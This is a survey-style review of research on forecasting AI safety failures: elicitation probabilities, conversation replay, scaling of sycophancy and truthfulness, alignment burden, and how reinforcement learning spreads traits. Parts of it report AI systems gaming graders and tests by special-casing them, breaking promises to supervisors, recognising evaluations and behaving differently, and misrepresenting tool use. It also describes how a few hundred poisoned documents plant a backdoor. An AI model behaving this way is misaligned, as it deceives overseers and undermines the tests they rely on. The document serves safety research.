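The method treats queries as independent draws from one fixed source. Real users change their wording after a refusal and share wording that works, so a query that was rare in the test can become common. When Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase 309 harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the elicitation probability often shifted by several powers of ten. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700.

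They still predicted the highest probabilities among unseen rewordings well. They fitted to a random 30 per cent of the rewordings and tested on the rest, so versions of the same request appeared on both sides and the test did not involve new kinds of request. Their more lasting contribution may be a method for estimating elicitation probabilities with a tenth to a twentieth of the usual number of samples, which makes it more practical to use real answers instead of one fixed sentence. The method requires access to the model's weights.

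The choice of queries matters even when nobody adapts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive output. They calculate the probability in stages rather than by extending a line. If one prompt in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and three in ten of those pass the last, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 per cent. As few as 200 model responses were enough for an estimate. But estimates for the same model varied substantially with the source of the prompts, so Eshra and colleagues present them as a way to compare models under fixed conditions rather than as rates to expect in use.

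### Replaying real conversations before a release

The most direct way to make test queries resemble those in deployment is to reuse queries from real users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and let the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour. After the release, the team measures how often each kind occurs in real use. OpenAI has started using the method in its pre-release safety reviews.

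The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and the team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. Across three of the releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time in the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts, which were right 54 per cent of the time. The method did not beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed.

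The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real system. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

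Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour. It identified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of those from real use and a similar percentage of those from simulated conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its elicitation probabilities will be lower in the test than in real use, and a forecast extrapolated from them would be too low.

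This method counts failures directly, so it cannot measure the rate of very rare ones. Williams and colleagues note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. They suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, but have not yet done so.

### Borrowing a guarantee from physics

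All these methods judge a model by its answers, so they depend on which queries somebody tried. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose looking inside the network instead. They want a coarse description of its internal signals and a limit on how much the discarded detail could change its behaviour. Their approach follows renormalisation, which physicists use to find which details of a system still matter at larger scales.

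A row of magnets shows how it works. Each magnet points up or down, and neighbours tend to agree. Let t be the correlation between neighbours, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are independent. In the simplest model of such a row, magnets two places apart have a correlation of t². If we ignore every second magnet, the rest form a row of the same kind, with

t_next = t².

If t starts at 0.9, five steps give 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. Magnets 32 places apart in the original row are therefore almost independent. The description is closed because t alone determines its next value.

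Most systems need several such numbers. Physicists call a number relevant if it grows from step to step and irrelevant if it shrinks. A number that halves at every step is about a thousand times smaller after ten steps, so a large-scale theory can usually leave it out, and physicists can estimate the resulting error. If we remove magnets from a flat grid instead of a row, the exact description of the rest includes new links between distant magnets, and dropping those links makes the description inexact.

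For a neural network, Greenspan and colleagues want a guarantee of the following form. Let c be the features that the description keeps, d and d′ two versions of the detail it discards, and X some behaviour that matters for safety. Then

|X(c, d) − X(c, d′)| ≤ ε.

If this held, no disturbance confined to the discarded detail could change X by more than ε, whether or not anyone had tested for it. If X is a probability, an ε of 0.001 would be small enough for predicting a test score but far too large for predicting a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance. Greenspan and colleagues think that a probabilistic version of the guarantee is more achievable than a strict one, but it would again leave room for rare exceptions.

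Networks also lack an obvious equivalent of distance. Candidates include the length of text over which a pattern extends, the amount of noise in an image generator, and the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel. Tools for finding features have something like a zoom setting, in that a general "scientist" feature may split into separate ones for Einstein and Turing when researchers allow the tool more features. But these tools don't put a bound on the effect of what they miss. Some details may also be "dangerously irrelevant", a term from physics for quantities that shrink as the description gets coarser but still alter the large-scale behaviour.

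Nobody has yet proved such a limit for a working language model. The established results mostly concern idealised cases, such as infinitely wide networks, where a fixed kernel determines how the outputs change. Greenspan and colleagues also list early work by themselves and others, including a less idealised theory of renormalisation in deep networks and software that generates artificial data with a known hierarchy of features. They plan to build a toy model for studying how features combine across scales, and then a general tool for real networks. They expect rigorous guarantees to come first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They do not know which methods will carry over from physics. They also say that the tool may require too much computation for the largest models and that the guarantees may weaken outside idealised cases.

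## How safety problems change with model size

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but no single scaling law can describe safety, because safety covers many separate problems. Some of these problems shrink in larger models, some get worse and some hardly change.

### Problems that move in different directions

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists earlier results for each problem, and the effect of model size differed between them. In 2022, Stephanie Lin and colleagues reported that the largest pretrained models were the least truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The same year, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right. In 2023, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more sycophantic, or readier to agree with the user's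 stated view. In 2024, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) within model families of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Most of those models are now obsolete. Canale measured truthfulness and sycophancy again, and added a test of risky dispositions, in seven Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. None had received corrective training. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose from 61 to 96 per cent. False answers on TruthfulQA fell from 53 to 12 per cent, reversing the 2022 trend much as GPT-4 did on Hindsight Neglect. The share of risky answers to questions about seeking power or wealth, survival, and accepting correction stayed between 37 and 48 per cent, with no clear trend.

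Whether a safety problem grows or shrinks with model size can also depend on how researchers define it. Canale cites a 2026 study of Qwen2.5 models that read images. Between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, their visual sycophancy rose from 72.4 to 95.3 per cent, while their reliance on shortcuts in the wording of the question fell from 27.5 to 4.7 per cent. Results on jailbreaks are also mixed. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew, but models without that training did not. In 2024, Cem Anil and colleagues found that when a long prompt contained example answers to other harmful requests, larger models complied after fewer examples.

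### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

These trends are hard to interpret because larger models are better at almost everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how many safety benchmarks simply track general ability. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and used the first principal component as an ability score, much as Ruan and colleagues did. This component explained 71 per cent of the variance. They then computed the rank correlation between ability and each safety score, with all safety scores oriented so that higher meant safer.

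| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82 per cent |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81 per cent |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79 per cent |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20 per cent |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31 per cent |
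| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67 per cent |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −88 per cent |

About half of the benchmarks correlated closely with ability. Pairs of ordinary tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent, so TruthfulQA looks like one more ability test. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a component built from 12 tests contains less noise than a single test. The jailbreak result, a correlation of −31 per cent, is hard to distinguish from zero with only 26 models, so it is better evidence against a strong positive link than for a real decline.

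Calibration shows how much can depend on the formula. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, and lower is better. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy·(1 − accuracy),

averaged over all levels of confidence. Take a model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A second model is 95 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. It is overconfident, yet its score is 0.0025 + 0.09, or about 0.09, which is much better. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for the calibration error alone. A developer could choose either measure and call it calibration.

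A rising safety score may therefore reflect only greater ability. Comparing the model with others of equal ability is a fairer test, and Canale recommends reporting trends both before and after allowing for ability. The improvement can still be real, because a model that gives fewer false answers misleads fewer people, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models alone will not solve. They also warn that a low correlation with ability does not make a benchmark good, since pure noise would have a low correlation too. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and they advise checking the correlations again as training methods change.

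### Measuring the effort to make a model safe

Canale proposes a different quantity, the alignment burden, which is the effort that a given method needs to hold one risk below a fixed target. The hypothesis is a power law,

B = a·N^α,

where N is model size and each risk has its own a and α. Effort can mean the number of failures that a fixed search finds, the data or compute needed to reach the target, or the ability lost on the way. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, an α below 1 means that safety takes a shrinking share of it. Above 1, the share grows without limit, which Canale calls alignment debt. The exponent depends on the training method and the test as well as on the risk, so a better method can change it.

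The work is a single-author preprint, but Canale registered the main analyses and decision rules in advance. In the first study, Canale reanalysed public data from Nikolaus Howe and colleagues, who had trained text classifiers to resist an automated attack. They used Pythia models of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale calculated the total compute used to defend a spam filter, including the search for attacks, up to the point where the attack succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time.

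Defence compute grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large needs about four times the compute to defend. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute was proportional to model size. As a share of pretraining compute, defence compute therefore fell from about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest.

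This estimate may be too low, because the training recipe changed with size. The smallest model went through 60 rounds against attacks that strengthened slowly, and the largest went through 5, which probably inflated the burden for small models. The four smallest models went through the same number of rounds, but they give an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the estimate is too low. When Howe's team had trained the classifiers against a weaker attack, none of them reached the target. The burden also leaves out the attacker's compute, and according to Canale's survey, Howe and colleagues found that attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did.

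### Four corrections in Qwen2.5

In the second study, Canale trained a small add-on for each of the seven Qwen2.5 models, keeping the model's own weights fixed, and counted how many training examples it took to reach the target without losing more than two points on the MMLU knowledge test. The intervals below are wider than 95 per cent intervals because they allow for several tests at once. Canale classed a burden as growing more slowly than the model only if the whole interval lay below 0.9.

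| Risk | Target | Exponent for compute | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | At most 10 per cent | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Slower than the model |
| Risky stated dispositions | At most 5 per cent | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Slower than the model |
| Sycophancy | At most 55 per cent agreement | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

Each example takes compute in proportion to N, so the exponent for the number of examples is exactly 1 lower than the exponent for compute. For false answers it is −1.05, so a model ten times as large needed about one eleventh as many examples. Sycophancy rose sharply with size in the uncorrected models, but the compute needed to correct it did not clearly grow faster than model size. Two extra runs of the largest model lowered the compute exponent for sycophancy to 0.83, but it is still undetermined. How common a problem is and how hard it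 is to fix can therefore scale differently.

Much of the result for truthfulness is due to the models' different starting points. The largest model began with 12 per cent false answers and needed to drop only 2 points to reach the target, while the smallest began with 53 per cent. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's initial error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 (interval 0.10 to 1.00). The exponent for dispositions hardly changed under a similar test.

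A replication on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters found exponents of −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions, which led to the same conclusions. But the conclusion about dispositions depended on the smallest model, which lost too much general knowledge during training to meet the target. Without that model, the exponent for dispositions was 0.85, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.52 to 1.20.

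The design has other limits. All the questions offered two options, so training may have taught the models to handle that format as well as to behave better. The 2,000 sycophancy items came from only 55 distinct questions. The Qwen2.5 models differ in depth, width and pretraining settings as well as size. The burden includes only the compute for training. It excludes evaluation, which took 45 to 71 per cent of the processor time for models with 3 billion or more parameters, and it excludes any search for failures, because the study didn't need one. Canale makes no claim about the largest current models.

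### Why small models give exponents that are too low

Even if each risk follows an exact power law in model size N, their total does not when the exponents differ. Suppose two risks have burdens of 100·N^0.5 and N^1.2, in arbitrary units. The local exponent, which is the slope of the total on logarithmic axes, is the average of 0.5 and 1.2 weighted by each risk's share of the total. At N = 1 the shares are 100/101 and 1/101, so the local exponent is 0.51. At N = 10,000 the burdens are 10,000 and about 63,100, so the second risk makes up 86 per cent of the total and the local exponent is 1.10.

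| Size N | Total burden | Burden per unit of size | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 332 | 33 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1,251 | 12.5 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 7,143 | 7.1 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 73,096 | 7.3 | 1.10 |
| 100,000 | 1,031,623 | 10.3 | 1.18 |

A power law fitted to the first three rows has an exponent of 0.55 and predicts a burden of about 15,000 at N = 10,000, which is nearly five times too low. Someone who stopped measuring at N = 1,000 would have seen the burden fall relative to N at every step and missed the reversal that came right after.

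Canale proves that this always happens when the terms are positive power laws with different exponents. As N grows, the shares w shift towards the faster-growing risks, and the local exponent rises at a rate of

Σ w·(α − average α)²

per unit of ln N. This is a variance, so it is never negative. Hoffmann's law for final loss bends for the same reason, since the floor E is a term with exponent zero. The proof does not cover a problem that levels off or disappears at some size, and in that case small models can give an exponent that is too high. A risk that nobody has detected is missing from the fit altogether, and if it grows faster than the visible ones, the fitted exponent is lower still.

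In the Qwen2.5 results, the exponent appears to rise with model size. Leaving out models below 3 billion parameters raised the exponent for dispositions from 0.48 to 0.71, though leaving out those below 7 billion gave 0.59. A curved fit gave local exponents at 72 billion parameters of 0.99 for dispositions and 1.15 for truthfulness (interval 0.04 to 2.34). These fits are imprecise, and Canale had not registered them in advance, but they leave open the possibility that the effort needed for correction already grows in proportion to model size among the largest of these models.

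### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Canale's fourth correction concerned a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger in the prompt. Canale planted one in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples removed it at only one size. The backdoor was in a frozen add-on that safety training could counteract but not edit, which may have made it unusually persistent.

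An attacker could plant a backdoor by publishing documents that end up in a model's training data. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which gets harder as datasets grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

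At every model size, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest model. If the larger model had needed the same share as the smallest, it would have needed about 5,400 documents.

The researchers tried only three amounts, so the number needed could have risen from just over 100 to just under 250 across these sizes without their noticing. Such a rise would give an exponent of about 0.3, still far below 1. The backdoors also took hold at similar stages of training in models of every size, which suggests that the true exponent is closer to zero.

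Larger models see more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, so the two effects might have cancelled. To separate them, Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data while keeping the model the same. Halving or doubling the clean data made little difference for the two smaller model sizes. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Dilution therefore seems to be weak, at least over these ranges.

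The attack gets easier as datasets grow, because an attacker has more places to publish a document that a developer might collect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also tested only simple behaviours. A behaviour that requires several steps in a particular situation might take more examples to teach.

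### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Size may also change the way models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether a capable model's mistakes will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or more like accidents. They give each model the same task at least 30 times and split its error:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. The main quantity, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error.

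Suppose two coding models each fail 10 per cent of the tests on their programs. The first passes each test nine times out of ten, so sampling it again usually fixes a failure. Its squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. The second always passes the same nine tests out of ten and fails the other, so sampling it again never fixes the failure, and its error-incoherence is 0.

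Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Their clearest result was that inconsistency accounted for a larger share of errors the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Because harder questions take longer, they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts of above-median length were much less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

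Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, the inconsistent share of errors stayed the same or rose, though the results were very noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on hard questions. In a toy task, transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As model size increased, bias (consistent error) fell much faster than variance (inconsistent error). From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

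In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objects that consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, the inconsistent share fell in four of the five groups of questions. RobertM also argues that the small models in the toy task had a large bias because they lacked ability, not because they had the wrong goal, so the task reveals little about misaligned goals. The ratio also ignores how large the errors are, so a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent although it hardly ever fails.

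Another reason for caution is that error-incoherence can rise simply because a model gets better, as in the coding example. If a model passes a single test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p·(1 − p), so its error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. A model that improves from 50 to 90 per cent on that test therefore goes from an error-incoherence of 0.5 to 0.9.

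One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, still expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

The scatter behind the result for length may come from the questions rather than the models. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning may be able to make more of the answer options seem plausible than a short one can. If so, the correlation would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence of how models fail on other kinds of task.

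The experiments also leave out the case that worries many safety researchers most, where the training objective differs from what people intended. Hägele and colleagues count this mismatch as one part of bias. The other part is the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective. They believe the mismatch was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. Where it is not, they expect it to dominate the errors of very capable models, because the other part of bias and the variance would both shrink towards zero.

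## Which behaviours reinforcement learning makes more common

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, so a gap between the training objective and what people intended matters most there. The laws for over-optimised rewards describe how much true quality a policy loses, but not which behaviours it learns instead. The natural coarse variable for that question is the trait rate, the share of a model's outputs that show a given trait, such as flattery or cheating on tests. A good theory would use measurements made before or early in training to predict which trait rates will rise.

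### How a better-rewarded trait spreads

Each round of reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The grader, which may be a reward model or a program, scores whole answers, so training also strengthens anything else the high-scoring answers have in common.

Suppose a coding model writes an honest program in 95 per cent of its attempts, and these programs pass the tests 80 per cent of the time. In the other 5 per cent it special-cases the tests by writing code that just returns the expected output for each test input, so it always passes. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the weight of every passing attempt and then rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent, and that the honest programs never improve. A special-cased attempt then has a weight of 2 and an honest one has an average weight of 1.8, so the odds of special-casing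 grow by a factor of 1.11 per round.

| Rounds | Share of attempts that special-case the tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 per cent |
| 10 | 13 per cent |
| 20 | 30 per cent |
| 40 | 78 per cent |
| 60 | 97 per cent |

The trait rate follows an S-curve, because the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each round. The rate reaches one half after 28 rounds. A trait that began at one in a million would take about 131 rounds, but it might never spread at all. Training can only reward behaviour that appears, and there is a 90 per cent chance that a sample of 100,000 attempts would contain no examples of the trait.

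### What holds by algebra alone

Let z be 1 for an answer that shows the trait and 0 for any other, and let w be the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. The new trait rate is the average of z·w over the old model's answers. Since w averages 1,

change in trait rate = Cov(z, w).

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. In the first round of the example, the covariance is 0.005, so the trait rate rises by half a percentage point. George Price published an equation of this form for natural selection in 1970.

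The equation holds for any trait and any training method, as long as the old model could already produce the new answers. No experiment could refute it, so a close match between its two sides is not evidence for a theory of training. The equation becomes a forecast only when somebody estimates w in advance, for example from the rewards the old model's answers would get.

### Training pressures as measurable quantities

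*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, developed it with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Most earlier arguments about these pressures were qualitative, so people who disagreed about whether training would produce a deceptive model, for example, had no common measure to settle it. The team hopes that developers who know which pressure drives a bad trait can remove the cause instead of training against the symptom. They report that TSD held up in experiments with several reinforcement learning pipelines.

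If researchers measure the pressures during a run and add them up, agreement with the observed change shows that the accounting is complete. To test whether the theory can forecast the change, they need to measure the pressures beforehand.

### When the best-rewarded trait becomes rarer

Estimating w from rewards is difficult because gradient descent adjusts parameters that many answers share. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) derives the effect for the first instant of training. The paper compares two quantities:

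covariance of trait and reward = Σ zₖ·rₖ + remainder

initial rate of change of the trait = Σ μₖ·zₖ·rₖ.

The trait can be any measurable property of an answer, such as the logarithm of its length. Each k is a direction in parameter space, and zₖ and rₖ measure how strongly the trait and the reward vary along it. The factor μₖ measures how much a small step in that direction changes the model's answers. The remainder is the part of the link between trait and reward that no small change in the parameters can express.

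The second line resembles an equation that Russell Lande introduced into genetics in 1979. In Lande's equation, the change in a population's average traits is the strength of selection multiplied by a table of genetic variances and covariances. Because of the covariances, breeders who select for one trait often change others too.

Because of the factors μₖ, a trait can be associated with high reward and still become rarer. Suppose the coding example also includes failed attempts, and the model has one adjustable preference for each of the three behaviours. Failed attempts earn 0, honest ones 0.8 and special-cased ones 1. If their shares are 10, 88 and 2 per cent, the average reward is 0.724. Plain gradient ascent raises each preference in proportion to the behaviour's share times its advantage over the average, which is 0.067 for honest work and 0.0055 for special-casing. Special-casing earns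 the most per attempt, but honest work is 44 times as common, so the preference for it rises much faster. Honest work therefore gains share from both other behaviours, and special-casing becomes rarer.

Later, when failures have disappeared and honest work makes up 98 per cent of attempts, the average reward is 0.804. Honest work now earns slightly less than average, and special-casing starts to spread. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted the wrong direction.

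The rate of special-casing is 2 per cent at both moments, but it is falling at the first and rising at the second. The rate therefore lacks closure, because it is not enough on its own to predict how it will change. In this small example, the three shares together are enough. The result also depends on the algorithm, since under the reweighting rule of the first example the share of the best-rewarded behaviour can never fall.

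### Why varied training may favour general strategies

The forum post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that reinforcement learning on more varied environments makes reward-seeking more likely. An environment here is a kind of task together with its grader. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader rewards and produces it, which is useful on any task with a grader.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why variety could have this effect. Training consists of 1,000 updates, split equally among M environments. In each environment, a local trick competes with a general strategy, which starts with a share of 5 per cent. Each update in an environment adds 0.02 to the local trick's log-weight there and 0.01 to the general strategy's. The trick is useless elsewhere, but half of the general strategy's gain carries over to every other environment.

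| Environments M | Gain of the local trick | Gain of the general strategy | Final share of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.0002 per cent |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 0.4 per cent |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 28 per cent |
| 10 | 2 | 5.5 | 64 per cent |
| 100 | 0.2 | 5.05 | 87 per cent |

The network learns the local trick twice as fast, but practises it less often as the number of environments grows. Every update strengthens the general strategy somewhat. If learning in one environment did not carry over to others, the general strategy would never rise above its initial 5 per cent, however varied the training. The prediction therefore depends on how well such strategies transfer, which researchers have to measure.

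*Select and Improve* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning taught models to use different strategies for different types of problem, rather than settle on one. The strategies were all present in the pretraining data, and the variety of that data made this possible. Such a model may keep many strategies that each work on only some problems. Choosing among existing strategies often contributed more in these experiments than improving them, so the mix of behaviours before reinforcement learning may deserve as much attention as the rewards.

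### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* bases its argument on a mathematical toy model that divides a language model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. The toy model has three variables for each environment: how often the language model reasons about reward, how well it performs when it does, and how well it performs when it does not. Each of these two skills improves faster the more the language model uses it. The speed of improvement also depends on a constant called the skill's learnability, and other constants set how much a gain in one environment carries over to others.

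In a single environment, reward-seeking can win either by performing better from the start, provided that the local skill does not catch up too quickly, or by starting level and improving fast enough to pull ahead. If all the environments are alike, the whole system reduces to the same three variables as a single environment, with learnabilities that increase with the number of environments.

In the post's results, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to dominate follows roughly a power law in how rare it is at first. The boundary between the two outcomes is almost a straight line on logarithmic axes. One plausible reason is that plain gradient ascent reinforces a rare pattern in proportion to how often it appears. A pattern that is ten times rarer then needs about ten times as much reinforcement from other environments to become common before the local skills close the gap.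 If that were exact, and a pattern that started at one in 1,000 needed 10 environments, one that started at one in 100,000 would need 1,000.

In a less uniform version, the environments were points in an abstract space, and nearby points shared more of their gains. Starting skills and learnabilities varied at random. The boundary had a similar slope for three arrangements of the points, including one in 100 dimensions. This suggests that the result does not depend on how the environments are arranged, but the evidence comes only from simulations of the same equations, not from a language model.

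*Physics of RL* explicitly assumes that reward-seeking is a single quantity, that transfers add linearly, and that neither skill helps the other. The result also requires reward-seeking to give an advantage on average and to transfer at least as well as the local skills. One commenter thought that drives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies easier to find, which would reverse the advantage. Another wanted the analysis to include a penalty for learning each skill. If reward-seeking only works by drawing on local skill, that penalty would leave little incentive to learn both.

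The post proposes testing the theory on small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and the starting rate. They would train on each environment separately, measure transfer to the others, and check whether training on more environments lets reward-seeking become dominant from a lower starting rate.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for its grader's approval behaves just like one that aims to be helpful, as long as the grader rewards helpful work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing the model's beliefs.

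They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy reads that the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. The other copy reads the reverse. Both then solve the same programming tasks. If R is the share of solutions in the compact style, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers compact) − logit R(grader prefers loops),

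where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to set the two parties against each other, because a helpful model that learned only about the grader might reasonably infer that users want the same thing. In some versions OpenAI's leadership takes the place of users.

To check the method, the team trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

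They then applied it to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader against another party rose during the run. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other. This suggests that the rise wasn't just due to later checkpoints absorbing invented documents better, which should have widened these other gaps too.

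The most striking test concerned honesty. The model had promised a supervisor something and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 per cent | 24 per cent | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 per cent | 9 per cent | 4.2 |

Reading that the grader rewards task completion barely changed how often the late checkpoint broke promises, while reading that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped it from lying. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced lying, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty at length.

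Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had an even larger effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations and all the checkpoints came from one run. It does not test the prediction about variety, because nobody trained a second o3 on fewer kinds of task for comparison.

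A small replication in December 2026 on Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, did not find the effect. Several explanations are possible. Training with less compute or fewer kinds of task would put less pressure on the model to track graders. A weaker model may not know enough about its own training to use such a strategy. The model may also fail to recall the implanted beliefs during a task, as Højmark and colleagues saw in some of their environments, or the rise may be specific to o3. The first two explanations are compatible with the theory, but unless someone states in advance how much variety or compute the effect requires, they could be used to explain away almost any negative result.

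### Weight changes that lie along one direction

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in a simple way, which would make trait rates easier to forecast. For each weight matrix, they subtract the weights before reinforcement learning from those after it, then split the difference into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. Each pattern is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a single pattern takes 8,192 numbers to describe, compared with 16.8 million for the full change.

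They kept only the largest pattern in each matrix, enlarged it to the size of the full change, and added it to the original model. On reasoning tests, the resulting model averaged 99.17 per cent of the fully trained model's accuracy. The paper also describes this as recovering over 99 per cent of the gain from training, but the figure is the reduced model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's. If training raised a score from 60 to 80 and the reduced model scored 79.2, it would reach 99 per cent of the trained model's accuracy but recover only 96 per cent of the gain.

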